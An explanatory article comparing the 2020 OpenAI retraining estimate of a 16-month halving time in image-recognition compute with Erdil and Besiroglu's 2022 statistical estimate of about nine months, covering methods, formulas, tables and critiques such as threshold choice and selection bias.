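# Erdil and Besiroglu's revised estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision

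## The 2020 estimate: retraining networks to match AlexNet

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in methods, such as better network designs or training procedures, that lets a neural network reach the same performance with less computation or data. Two studies have estimated its speed in image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of the AI company OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) of the research group Epoch fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

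Forecasters want an estimate of algorithmic progress because computation, the other big input to AI, is fairly easy to count. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computation used to train frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. Better methods get more out of each unit of computation, but that gain has to be estimated. Small differences in the rate also compound. Over ten years, halving the computation needed for a fixed result every 16 months reduces it by a factor of about 180, while halving it every nine months reduces it by a factor of more than 10,000. That difference equals about two and a half years of growth in training computation at the rate Epoch AI reports. Estimates for recent systems are higher still. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that frontier models need about six times less computation each year to reach the same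 capability.

### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A network's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its final training run, excluding trial runs and abandoned designs. Training goes through the set of example images many times, and each full pass through the set is an epoch. For each image, the network first computes an answer (the forward pass). The training program then works out how to adjust the network's weights (the backward pass), which takes about twice as many FLOP. Training compute is therefore about three times the FLOP in one forward pass, multiplied by the number of images and the number of epochs.

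The halving time, also called the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, is the time in which algorithmic progress halves the training compute needed for a fixed performance. If the halving time is T months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. The 2020 estimate of 16 months gives a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, per year, and the 2022 estimate of 8.95 months before rounding gives 2.53. Forecasters often prefer orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and in those units the two rates are 0.23 and 0.40 per year.

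Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. A training run that uses ten times the compute of a 2012 run, with methods four times as efficient, has 40 times the effective compute. In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that announced the 2020 result, Hernandez and Brown compare this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012.

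### The experiment

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 a yearly contest used part of it to compare image-recognition programs. The 2012 contest had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Top-1 accuracy is the share of new test images for which the network ranks the correct label first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, set off the wave of interest in neural networks, which made it a natural starting point for a long trend.

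Hernandez and Brown trained an open-source copy of AlexNet for 90 epochs. It reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which they used as the target. The 2012 paper reported 83.0%, possibly with a different method of testing images. Hernandez and Brown then trained open-source versions of 14 later networks, mostly with the settings that came with the code, and recorded the epoch at which each first reached the target. For a fifteenth, EfficientNet-b0, they relied on figures from its designers. They calculated the compute each design needed to match AlexNet by multiplying FLOP per image, images per epoch and the number of epochs needed.

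AlexNet, at one end of the series, needs 0.77 billion FLOP for a forward pass on one image. Multiplying that by three, by 1.28 million images and by 90 epochs gives 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, at the other end, needs 0.39 billion and matched AlexNet in four epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10^15, or 44 times less. Other counts for AlexNet are higher. Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10^17, and *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, arrives at 6.5 × 10^17. Part of the spread arises because the textbook counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, while Hernandez and Brown's figure per image is consistent with counting them as one. This choice doesn't affect the ratio as long as both networks are counted the same way.

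Six networks held the record for lowest compute at some point between 2012 and 2019. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public log of these records.

| Network | Date | Epochs to match AlexNet | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from fewer FLOP per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
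| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but less in total, because it needed an eleventh of the epochs. The ShuffleNets, designed for mobile phones, needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but used very little compute per image. Many well-known designs never held the record for least compute. ResNet-50, far more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, reached AlexNet's level with only 2.2 times less compute, and VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet did. The trend follows the network that needed the least compute at each date, and the typical new network needed more.

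A 44-fold saving is 5.46 halvings, since 2^5.46 is 44. Over the seven years from June 2012 to May 2019, that is one halving every 15.4 months. A straight line through all six records on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months, which rounds to the published 16. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of computation per dollar every two years, would have yielded an 11-fold saving over the same period.

### How far the procedure moves the result

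Hernandez and Brown changed few settings, but their change to the learning rate schedule mattered a good deal. The learning rate controls how much the training program adjusts the weights at each step, and programmers usually lower it during training. Under the schedule that came with the code, the rate dropped tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, so the timing of the drop was determining the result. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. Final accuracy hardly changed, but measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four.

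Based on the figures in the table, if GoogLeNet had needed 31 epochs instead of 8, it would have used only about 1.1 times less training compute than AlexNet, instead of 4.3 times less. For ShuffleNet v2, 31 epochs would have reduced the saving from 25 times to 16. One could see the smoother schedule as a fair test of what the newer designs can do or as tuning that AlexNet did not get, and the experiment gives no way to choose between these readings.

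The estimate also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. The copy reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs and finished at 79.1%, so the last 28 epochs added almost nothing but still count in full towards the baseline. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping at 62 would have reduced the total saving from 44 times to 30. The estimate is also sensitive to the training length of EfficientNet-b0, which needed only four epochs in a run by its designers with a shortened warm-up (the opening stretch of training at a low learning rate). One more epoch would have reduced the saving to about 35 times.

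These changes make the 44-fold estimate uncertain, but they affect the halving time less because it depends on the logarithm of that factor. The halving time stays at around a year and a half under most of them. A 30-fold gain over seven years, for example, is a halving every 17 months. With ShuffleNet v2 at 31 epochs, the trend up to mid-2018 would have given a halving time of about 18 months, instead of the measured 16.

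The causes of the saving are less clear than its size. Hernandez and Brown ran a few tests in which they removed or altered one feature of a network, but they mostly reasoned from what the designers had said. They credit sparsity, meaning fewer connections between neighbouring layers, with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold saving. That would leave a factor of 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold saving for two other ideas, batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. EfficientNet added a further factor of 1.8, which its designers attributed largely to an automated search over possible designs. Some of the gain came from matching a network's size to the task, since shrinking ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's lower accuracy cut its compute by a factor of 2.1.

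### Other tasks, and what the method cannot count

Image recognition progressed the slowest of the fields Hernandez and Brown examined. In English-to-French translation, they compared Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, with the Transformer, the 2017 design that later language models build on. Training Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The smaller version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for its whole run and passed Seq2Seq's score a fifth of the way through. It therefore matched Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute three years later, a halving every six months. The Transformer also needed nine times less compute than GNMT, a translation system released one year before it, a halving every four months.

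The game-playing figures show even faster progress but are weaker evidence. AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at the board game Go with eight times less compute about a year later. A new training run of OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 matched the earlier version's skill with five times less compute two months later, a halving every 25 days. Each figure compares two systems from one research group over a short period, and Hernandez and Brown say that such rates belong to "a different regime" from a trend across a whole field. The original Dota run also needed some of its compute because the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks during the ten months of training.

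Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that all these tasks had attracted heavy investment and visible success, and that progress on a neglected or difficult problem might look quite different. They also count only the final training run, so their figure of 44 leaves out the compute used in the search that produced EfficientNet, though some other innovations saved work by making networks easier to tune.

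On balance they think 44 is too low. Some of their reasons are minor. The designers of later networks aimed for high final accuracy and had no reason to optimise for reaching 79.1% quickly. The copy of AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original. The count also excludes savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from software that uses graphics chips more fully.

Hernandez and Brown's main reason is that the study can measure a saving only between two systems that both reach AlexNet's accuracy, and no system did before AlexNet. The experiment therefore counts AlexNet's own advance as zero, although scaling up the methods of 2011 to the same accuracy might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They suggest that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to match it at Go, and that new capabilities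 might account for a further factor of 100 or more. The logic is hard to fault, but these figures are guesses about training runs that nobody has carried out. The 16-month estimate is enough for judging how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls, but predicting when a new ability will arrive also requires the progress that the method leaves out.

The same doubt applies to the largest number in the paper. The compute used in the biggest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold saving from ShuffleNet v2 to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a calculation they call more speculative than the rest of their work. The calculation applies a saving measured on small image networks to systems that translate text or play Go. They argue that 25 is probably conservative because efficiency improved faster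 in those other fields and because the figure leaves out the value of achieving something for the first time.

They also name scaling laws as a possible remedy. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. With one for an older method, a researcher can estimate how much compute that method would have needed to reach modern performance, without training the model.

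## The 2022 estimate: a statistical model of published networks

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu took up the idea of using scaling laws. They gathered ImageNet results that researchers had published over a decade, rather than retraining any networks, and estimated the compute and data behind each result. They then fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on compute, data and the year. If networks from 2018 tend to beat networks from 2015 that had the same compute and data, the fitted formula includes the difference in the effect of the year, which Erdil and Besiroglu interpret as algorithmic progress.

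This approach can use networks that never reached the same accuracy, and it draws on the whole field instead of the few record holders. But the evidence is observational. Hernandez and Brown could run two designs on the same images and count the FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu fit a formula to past results, so they have to separate the effect of time from everything else that changed over the same period.

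### The data

Erdil and Besiroglu started from a dataset that the MIT researcher Neil Thompson and colleagues had compiled, and extended it to 124 networks. For each network, they needed the year, the top-1 accuracy, the number of training images and the training compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations of old designs. A team that rebuilds a 2014 network in 2019 usually has better software and training methods than the original designers, so neither year would accurately date the result. They also left out networks found by automated architecture search, such as EfficientNet-b0, because the training total doesn't include the compute spent on the search.

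Few papers report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate most of it. Where a paper gave enough detail about the network, they counted operations as Hernandez and Brown had. Otherwise they multiplied the training time by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the program achieved. Five chips running for two days, each with a peak of 10^13 FLOP per second, would come to about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP at 30% of peak speed. The 30% figure is a rule of thumb that they often used when they had nothing better. If the true share was 15%, the estimate would be double the correct figure.

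Noise in the compute figures would tend to make compute look less useful than it is. Because later networks also used more compute, the model would then attribute some of compute's effect to the passage of time, and the estimated halving time would be too short.

### The formula

Predicted top-1 accuracy is the product of a compute term and a data term:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

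D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(data)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for x = 0 and 0.95 for x = 3. The logarithms are natural.

The coefficient α_compute measures how much accuracy a network gains from more compute, and α_year measures how much it gains from a later year's methods with compute held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu call progress that raises C compute-augmenting because it acts like having more compute. In the data term, β_data measures the gain from more training images, and β_year measures the gain from later data-augmenting methods, which act like having more images. The constants α₁ and β₁ set the level for 2012.

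Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of compute or data limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is. A network trained with unlimited compute on few images has σ(C) close to 1, but its accuracy can't exceed σ(D).

For accurate networks, the formula approximates an ordinary scaling law. When x is large, σ(x) is roughly 1 − e^(−x), so the predicted error is roughly e^(−C) + e^(−D). Since C contains the logarithm of compute, e^(−C) is a constant multiplied by compute^(−α_compute), and e^(−D) has the same form for data. Each part of the error therefore shrinks by a fixed percentage whenever its input doubles, as in the scaling laws that researchers fit to language models. The year terms also make both parts shrink over time. The approximation is poor for weak networks, giving AlexNet an accuracy of 42% when the full formula gives 61%.

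### From coefficients to a halving time

AlexNet shows how the formula works. If one measures compute and data as multiples of what AlexNet used, both logarithms are zero for AlexNet itself, and only the constants remain. The fitted values are 0.889 for α₁ and 1.783 for β₁, so

accuracy = σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 ≈ 0.61

AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy was about 63%. In the formula, the 0.856 also limits any network trained on AlexNet's images with 2012 methods to 86% accuracy, however much compute it uses.

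The fitted value of α_year is 0.159 and that of α_compute is 0.154. One year of progress raises C by 0.159, from 0.889 to 1.048. With the data term unchanged, predicted accuracy rises from 60.7% to 63.4%. To get the same rise from compute alone, a 2012 team would have needed k times as much of it, where 0.154 × log(k) = 0.159. That makes k = e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. The halving time is the time in which progress adds as much to C as a doubling of compute does:

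T = log(2) × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8.1 months

The published mean halving time is a little longer, at 8.95 months. It comes from bootstrapping, a way of judging how much a result depends on the particular data used. Erdil and Besiroglu drew many new samples of networks from their dataset, with some networks appearing more than once and others not at all, then refitted the formula to each sample and averaged the resulting halving times. Ninety-five percent of these fell between 3.55 and 25.40 months.

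That interval is very wide. At one end, the compute needed falls tenfold each year, and at the other it falls by a factor of 1.4, about the pace of Moore's law. The 2020 figure of 16 months lies well inside the interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The paper also gives a logarithmic rate of 100.96% a year for the growth of effective compute from better algorithms. This rate is the ratio of α_year to α_compute, and it means that effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling. The interval around it runs from 24.60% to 215.18%, or growth by a factor of 1.3 to 8.6 a year. That would mean halving times between about 4 and 34 months, so the slow end is less certain than the 25 months in the headline result suggests.

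For data, the corresponding rate is 37.64% a year, or a factor of about 1.5, with an interval from −46.95% to 134.46%. The interval includes zero, so the fit can't establish that later methods made better use of the same number of images.

The nine-month figure covers only the compute term. If later methods also use data more efficiently, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy falls faster than that, at a rate that depends on the accuracy chosen.

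### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu also asked how much of the rise in accuracy came from algorithms and how much from compute and data. The answer depends on the order in which one makes the changes, because an improvement raises accuracy more in a weak network than in one already near its maximum accuracy. Whichever change comes first therefore accounts for more of the rise.

If the effect of time on the data term is ignored, the formula predicts 74.3% accuracy for a hypothetical 2016 network with ten times AlexNet's compute and the same training images. This is 13.6 percentage points above AlexNet. Applying the four years of progress in methods first adds 9.6 points, and the extra compute then adds 4.0. Applying the extra compute first adds 5.8 points, and the four years of progress then add 7.8.

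The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. In this example, algorithms account for 8.7 points (64% of the gain) and compute for 4.9 (36%). Adding data as a third factor would give six orders to average over. The method handles order fairly, but it can't correct for errors in the fitted formula.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to 11 pairs of well-known networks. The table shows seven of the pairs, and each figure is a percentage of the gain in accuracy. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet-50. BiT-L and the ViT networks are later systems that Google first trained on far larger collections of images. ViT stands for vision transformer, which adapts the Transformer design to images.

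| From | To | Compute-augmenting algorithms | Data-augmenting algorithms | All algorithms | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 59.7 | 5.2 | 64.9 | 35.1 | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 64.7 | 5.9 | 70.6 | 29.3 | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 35.9 | 4.9 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 12.1 |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 36.0 | 5.6 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 14.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 29.2 | 6.0 | 35.2 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
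| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 20.5 | 4.4 | 24.9 | 49.8 | 25.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 24.2 | 6.1 | 30.3 | 41.6 | 28.1 |

Across the pairs, algorithms account for 25% to 70% of the gain. Compute's share varies less, from 29% to 50% in the paper's table, though the text says 30% to 55%. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the summary that Erdil and Besiroglu posted with the paper, gives the overall split as about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These figures fit the pairs that run from AlexNet to the later Google networks. In the six pairs that start from ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101, data contributes 21% to 28% and algorithms at most 35%.

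Erdil and Besiroglu attribute almost two thirds of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms, and none to data, because both networks trained on the same 1.28 million images. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, they attribute a quarter to algorithms, half to compute and a quarter to data. They conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

The algorithmic share falls in the later pair because Google added so much compute and data, and the fall doesn't show that invention slowed down. The formula includes a network's date but not its design, and it assumes the same amount of algorithmic progress every year. About three years separate ResNeXt-101 from BiT-L and three and a half separate AlexNet from ResNet-50, so the formula assigns similar amounts of algorithmic progress to the two pairs. BiT-L is an enlarged ResNet, but the formula would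 have assigned the same amount to a completely new design from the same year.

The label "algorithmic" is also rather loose, since the year terms capture anything that improved accuracy over time apart from the quantity of compute and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly attributes the several-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for more recent models to better data as well as better algorithms.

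Compute-augmenting progress accounts for 80% to 92% of the algorithmic share, or between four and 11 times as much of the gain as data-augmenting progress. Erdil and Besiroglu ran the Shapley calculation separately for the two kinds of progress because growth rates alone aren't enough to compare their contributions. The formula is non-linear, and a small increase in effective data can matter a lot to a network that is short of data. The lead of compute-augmenting progress is smaller in the later pairs. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute budgets had grown fast enough by then to make savings on compute less valuable.

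The choice of scale for measuring accuracy makes little difference. Rises from 60% to 65% and from 90% to 95% are both five percentage points, but the second halves the number of mistakes. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation with log odds, a scale that gives more weight to gains near 100%, algorithms' share of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L fell only from 24.9% to 24.0%.

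One column of the paper's table seems to contain a mistake. It gives the fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, but the other rows imply about 13.8. The Shapley shares come from the formula's predictions, so the mistake doesn't necessarily affect them.

### Weaknesses in the fit

The main statistical problem is that quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. A fitting program looks for the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most probable, but that probability has several separate peaks of similar height, and the program can settle on any of them. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this to the size and quality of the dataset. They used bootstrapping because the usual formula for standard errors assumes a single peak and gave unreliable results.

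Bootstrapping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Depending on the version of the formula, between 2% and 5% of the samples led to one of the other peaks, with very different coefficients. A 95% interval leaves out only the most extreme 2.5% of samples at each end, so these samples could shift its limits. The central estimate of eight or nine months is more reliable than the limits of 4 and 25 months.

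The data terms were harder to estimate than the compute terms. More than half of the networks trained on the same 1.28 million images, so comparing them gives no information about the value of extra images. Most of the rest were first trained on a larger and more varied collection and then adjusted to ImageNet, which isn't the same as having more ImageNet pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu tried adding a parameter for how well such training carries over, but it didn't improve the fit. To get usable estimates for the data terms, they had to supply priors, which are assumptions about plausible values made before the fit. The finding that progress is mostly compute-augmenting depends partly on those assumptions.

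Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that progress was steady. They could have estimated efficiency separately for each year, but most of their networks are recent, and the early years would have had too few to give stable results. They considered a single rate the less bad option and warn readers not to conclude that progress was constant. The nine-month figure is an average over a decade, and the study cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

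Separating the effects of time and compute is difficult for a similar reason. Researchers used more compute as the years passed, and if they had all increased it in step, no statistical method could have told the two effects apart. The estimate depends on networks from the same year that used very different amounts of compute. This variation is enough to estimate the separate effects of time and compute, but too small to show how they interact.

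Erdil and Besiroglu instead had to assume how methods and compute interact. In their formula, a year of progress is equivalent to 2.8 times more compute for every network, so better methods and more compute can always substitute for each other. In an online reply to readers, one of the two said that this can't be exactly right and advised against using the formula for unusual combinations of compute, data and methods. Few published networks have such combinations, because researchers have little reason to tune the newest methods for tiny amounts of compute, and methods built for large networks often do worse than older ones when scaled down. Yet people are likely to use a halving time to compare such combinations, for example the methods of 2012 and 2022 at the same compute.

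The formula also implies that a network with unlimited compute and data would reach 100% accuracy. Even a network that classified every image correctly would score lower, because at least 1% or 2% of ImageNet's labels are probably wrong. This flaw in the formula matters little for a study of the past decade, when most networks were well below the limit, but it would matter for predictions of accuracy above about 90%. When Erdil, Besiroglu and others later adapted the approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they added the year terms to a standard scaling law, which includes a constant for the error that remains however large the model or dataset.

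The most serious problem may be ImageNet itself. In the online discussion, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that it is a poor test of computer vision, and said they used it because newer and better tests had no results for older networks. Researchers had spent a decade competing on ImageNet, and some of what they learned helps only on that test. For example, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images score lower on ImageNet but can do better than ordinary networks after further training on other image collections. The formula counts a trick that raises only the ImageNet score as algorithmic progress, so part of the nine-month rate may reflect gains specific to ImageNet.

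## Why the two figures differ, and how far the method can be trusted

The gap between the two figures could be due to chance alone, because 16 months lies inside the 2022 interval. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that their figure is shorter because AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target and because Hernandez and Brown's retraining missed improvements in the software that runs networks on chips. Neither reason explains much of the gap when checked against the published numbers.

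### The accuracy threshold

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach one fixed accuracy, so their result could depend on the accuracy they chose. An early network can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, which leaves little for later methods to save. It may never reach a hard target, however much compute it uses, so better methods account for almost all of the gain there. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that a threshold as low as AlexNet's makes progress look slower than it was. They give AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, but that is roughly its top-1 error rate.

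To show how much the threshold matters, they used their fitted formula to calculate the halving time at five levels of accuracy.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as variation by about a factor of ten, but that depends entirely on the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. The top row also fits their argument poorly. Its threshold is close to AlexNet's accuracy, and the formula gives a halving time of 7.72 months there, about half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. If the easy threshold explained the gap, the formula should give about 16 months there. Erdil and Besiroglu don't make this comparison, but it follows from their table.

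The halving time is as short as 0.67 months because the formula limits how much accuracy compute can achieve. With AlexNet's training images and 2012 methods, the limit is 86%, so no amount of compute reaches 88%. Later methods raise the limit slowly, and under the fitted coefficients it passes 88% only in about 2023. When the limit is only just above 88%, reaching 88% takes an enormous amount of compute, and even a tiny rise in the limit cuts that amount drastically.

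The milder variation in the other rows also rests on weak evidence. If later methods had improved only the use of compute, the formula would give 8.1 months at every accuracy below the limit. All the differences come from β_year, the coefficient for better use of data, which has a fitted value of 0.019. For a 2012 network aiming at 60%, a year of improvement in the use of data lowers the required value of C by 0.009, compared with 0.159 from better use of compute. At 84%, just under the limit, the reduction from better use of data is 0.135. But the interval for β_year runs from −0.036 to 0.089. If the true value is zero, the threshold makes no difference, and if it is negative, progress is slower at higher thresholds.

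One reader of Erdil and Besiroglu's online summary took the threshold argument to show that gains from algorithms are "much larger on harder tasks", and inferred that halting larger training runs would delay advanced AI by years at best. Another reader objected that such comparisons can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, since researchers need compute to discover better methods. The table gives little support to the claim that gains are larger on harder tasks.

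Hernandez and Brown had also worried about the threshold, so they briefly checked a second one, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. EfficientNet-b1 reached it in 71 epochs with a tenth of ResNet-50's compute. They put the halving time at 17 months and were surprised that it was so close to the 16 months they had found at AlexNet's level.

Hernandez and Brown's 17-month halving time for training to ResNet-50's accuracy is hard to reproduce. Their table gives a tenfold saving over four years, which is 3.32 halvings, or one every 14.5 months. The four years may be rounded up, since their comparison of the compute needed to run trained networks gives three and a half years for progress from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet. A tenfold saving over that period would mean a halving every 12.6 months. For running trained networks, they found halving times of 15 months at AlexNet's level and 13 at ResNet-50's.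 Harder targets may therefore have seen slightly faster progress, as Erdil and Besiroglu expected, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap between Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's nine.

### Software and the choice of networks

Software libraries such as cuDNN, which carry out a network's basic operations on graphics chips, improved a great deal over the decade. Hernandez and Brown ran old and new designs on the same modern software. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this comparison leaves out software gains that the published results from each year include.

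Gains from software and cheaper computing can be large. In DAWNBench, a contest for fast and cheap training, entrants cut the cost of reaching roughly ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown attribute this to better algorithms and chips, lower prices, and fuller use of the chips.

But a faster library mainly lets a chip perform more FLOP per second. It doesn't reduce the number of FLOP in a training run, which is the quantity used in both studies. Software speed could affect the 2022 estimate only where Erdil and Besiroglu calculated compute from training time, often assuming that programs achieved 30% of a chip's peak speed. If the true share rose from 20% to 40% over the decade, their figures would overstate the compute of early networks and understate that of later ones, and the difference would appear as algorithmic progress. Even if this affected every network,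 it would add only one false halving in ten years, whereas the two studies differ by about six halvings.

The studies also used different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks found through architecture search, which ruled out EfficientNet-b0, the last record holder in the 2020 series. This makes little difference, because without EfficientNet the 2020 series ends with ShuffleNet v2, whose 25-fold reduction in compute over six years is a halving every 15.5 months.

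The two samples represent different things, which could matter more. From 2017 on, most of Hernandez and Brown's record holders were small networks for phones, and they counted each network's training compute only until it reached AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu took up to three of the best networks from each paper and recorded their final accuracy, which is what most designers were trying to improve. This difference might shorten the 2022 figure, but that is an inference, since neither paper estimates the effect.

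### When better teams use more compute, or less

The 2022 method has another problem, which a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't fix. The formula assumes that all networks from a given year have equally good methods. But some teams have better methods than others, and those teams may also use more or less compute than their rivals. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out the consequences for *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which adapted the approach to text.

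Suppose the best teams also use the most compute. Their networks do better partly because of better methods, but the formula has no variable for the quality of a team's methods, so the fit attributes the whole advantage to compute. This makes compute look more valuable than it is, so a year of progress seems to be worth less compute and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the best teams use less compute than others, the error reverses and the estimated rate is too high.

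Companies with better algorithms could plausibly use either more data and compute or less. Whitfill points out that companies with the largest datasets often also have the best engineers. On the other hand, a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has little reason to pay for more data and compute.

For a simplified case with one input, his result reduces to a short formula:

estimated rate = (g − s × k) / (1 + k)

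Here g is the true yearly rate of progress and s is the yearly growth of the input, both in natural logarithms. The term k measures how the quality of methods changes as a team's input rises above the usual level for its year. If k is zero, the estimate is correct.

Some made-up numbers for vision show how sensitive the estimate is to k. Suppose the true halving time is 16 months (g = 0.52) and compute grows 2.7-fold a year (s = 1). If k = −0.25, networks with twice the usual compute for their year have methods that are 16% less efficient. That modest tendency would produce an estimated halving time of 8.1 months. If k = +0.25, the estimate would be more than three years.

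Whitfill tested the argument with simulations based on the dataset sizes and dates in the language-model study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods and larger datasets had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed methods vary between teams, and he advises against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

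Whitfill also has one piece of evidence from experiments that held the algorithm fixed. In those experiments, the exponent describing how extra data reduces a language model's error was about 0.37, while the observational study estimated it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the study may have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the experiments and the study differ in many other ways.

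His argument isn't specific to text, and he says the problem affects almost all estimates from observational data. For vision, the direction of the error is unclear. Large companies had both big budgets and strong researchers, which would make the nine-month estimate too long, but some designers put their ingenuity into networks that needed little compute, which would make it too short. One could run a similar check on ImageNet by training a single design at many sizes and comparing the effect of compute with the fitted coefficient of 0.154. Hernandez and Brown's experiment avoids this problem because they counted the FLOP each network needed and didn't have to estimate how compute affects performance.

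### Innovations that save more at larger scale

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also gives a year of progress the same value at every scale, an assumption that experiments on language models cast doubt on. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the observational study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

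They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a network at a time. Starting from a small modern Transformer, they measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error with an older component. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for innovations they didn't test, such as better training text, raised the total to about 76. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

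They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an amount of compute typical of 2023, the ratio rose to 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Everything else added a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that gain. Other changes to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affected how it scaled.

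On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, a scale-independent improvement shifts the line sideways, while a scale-dependent one can make it steeper. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula can represent only the sideways shift, because α_compute is the same in every year.

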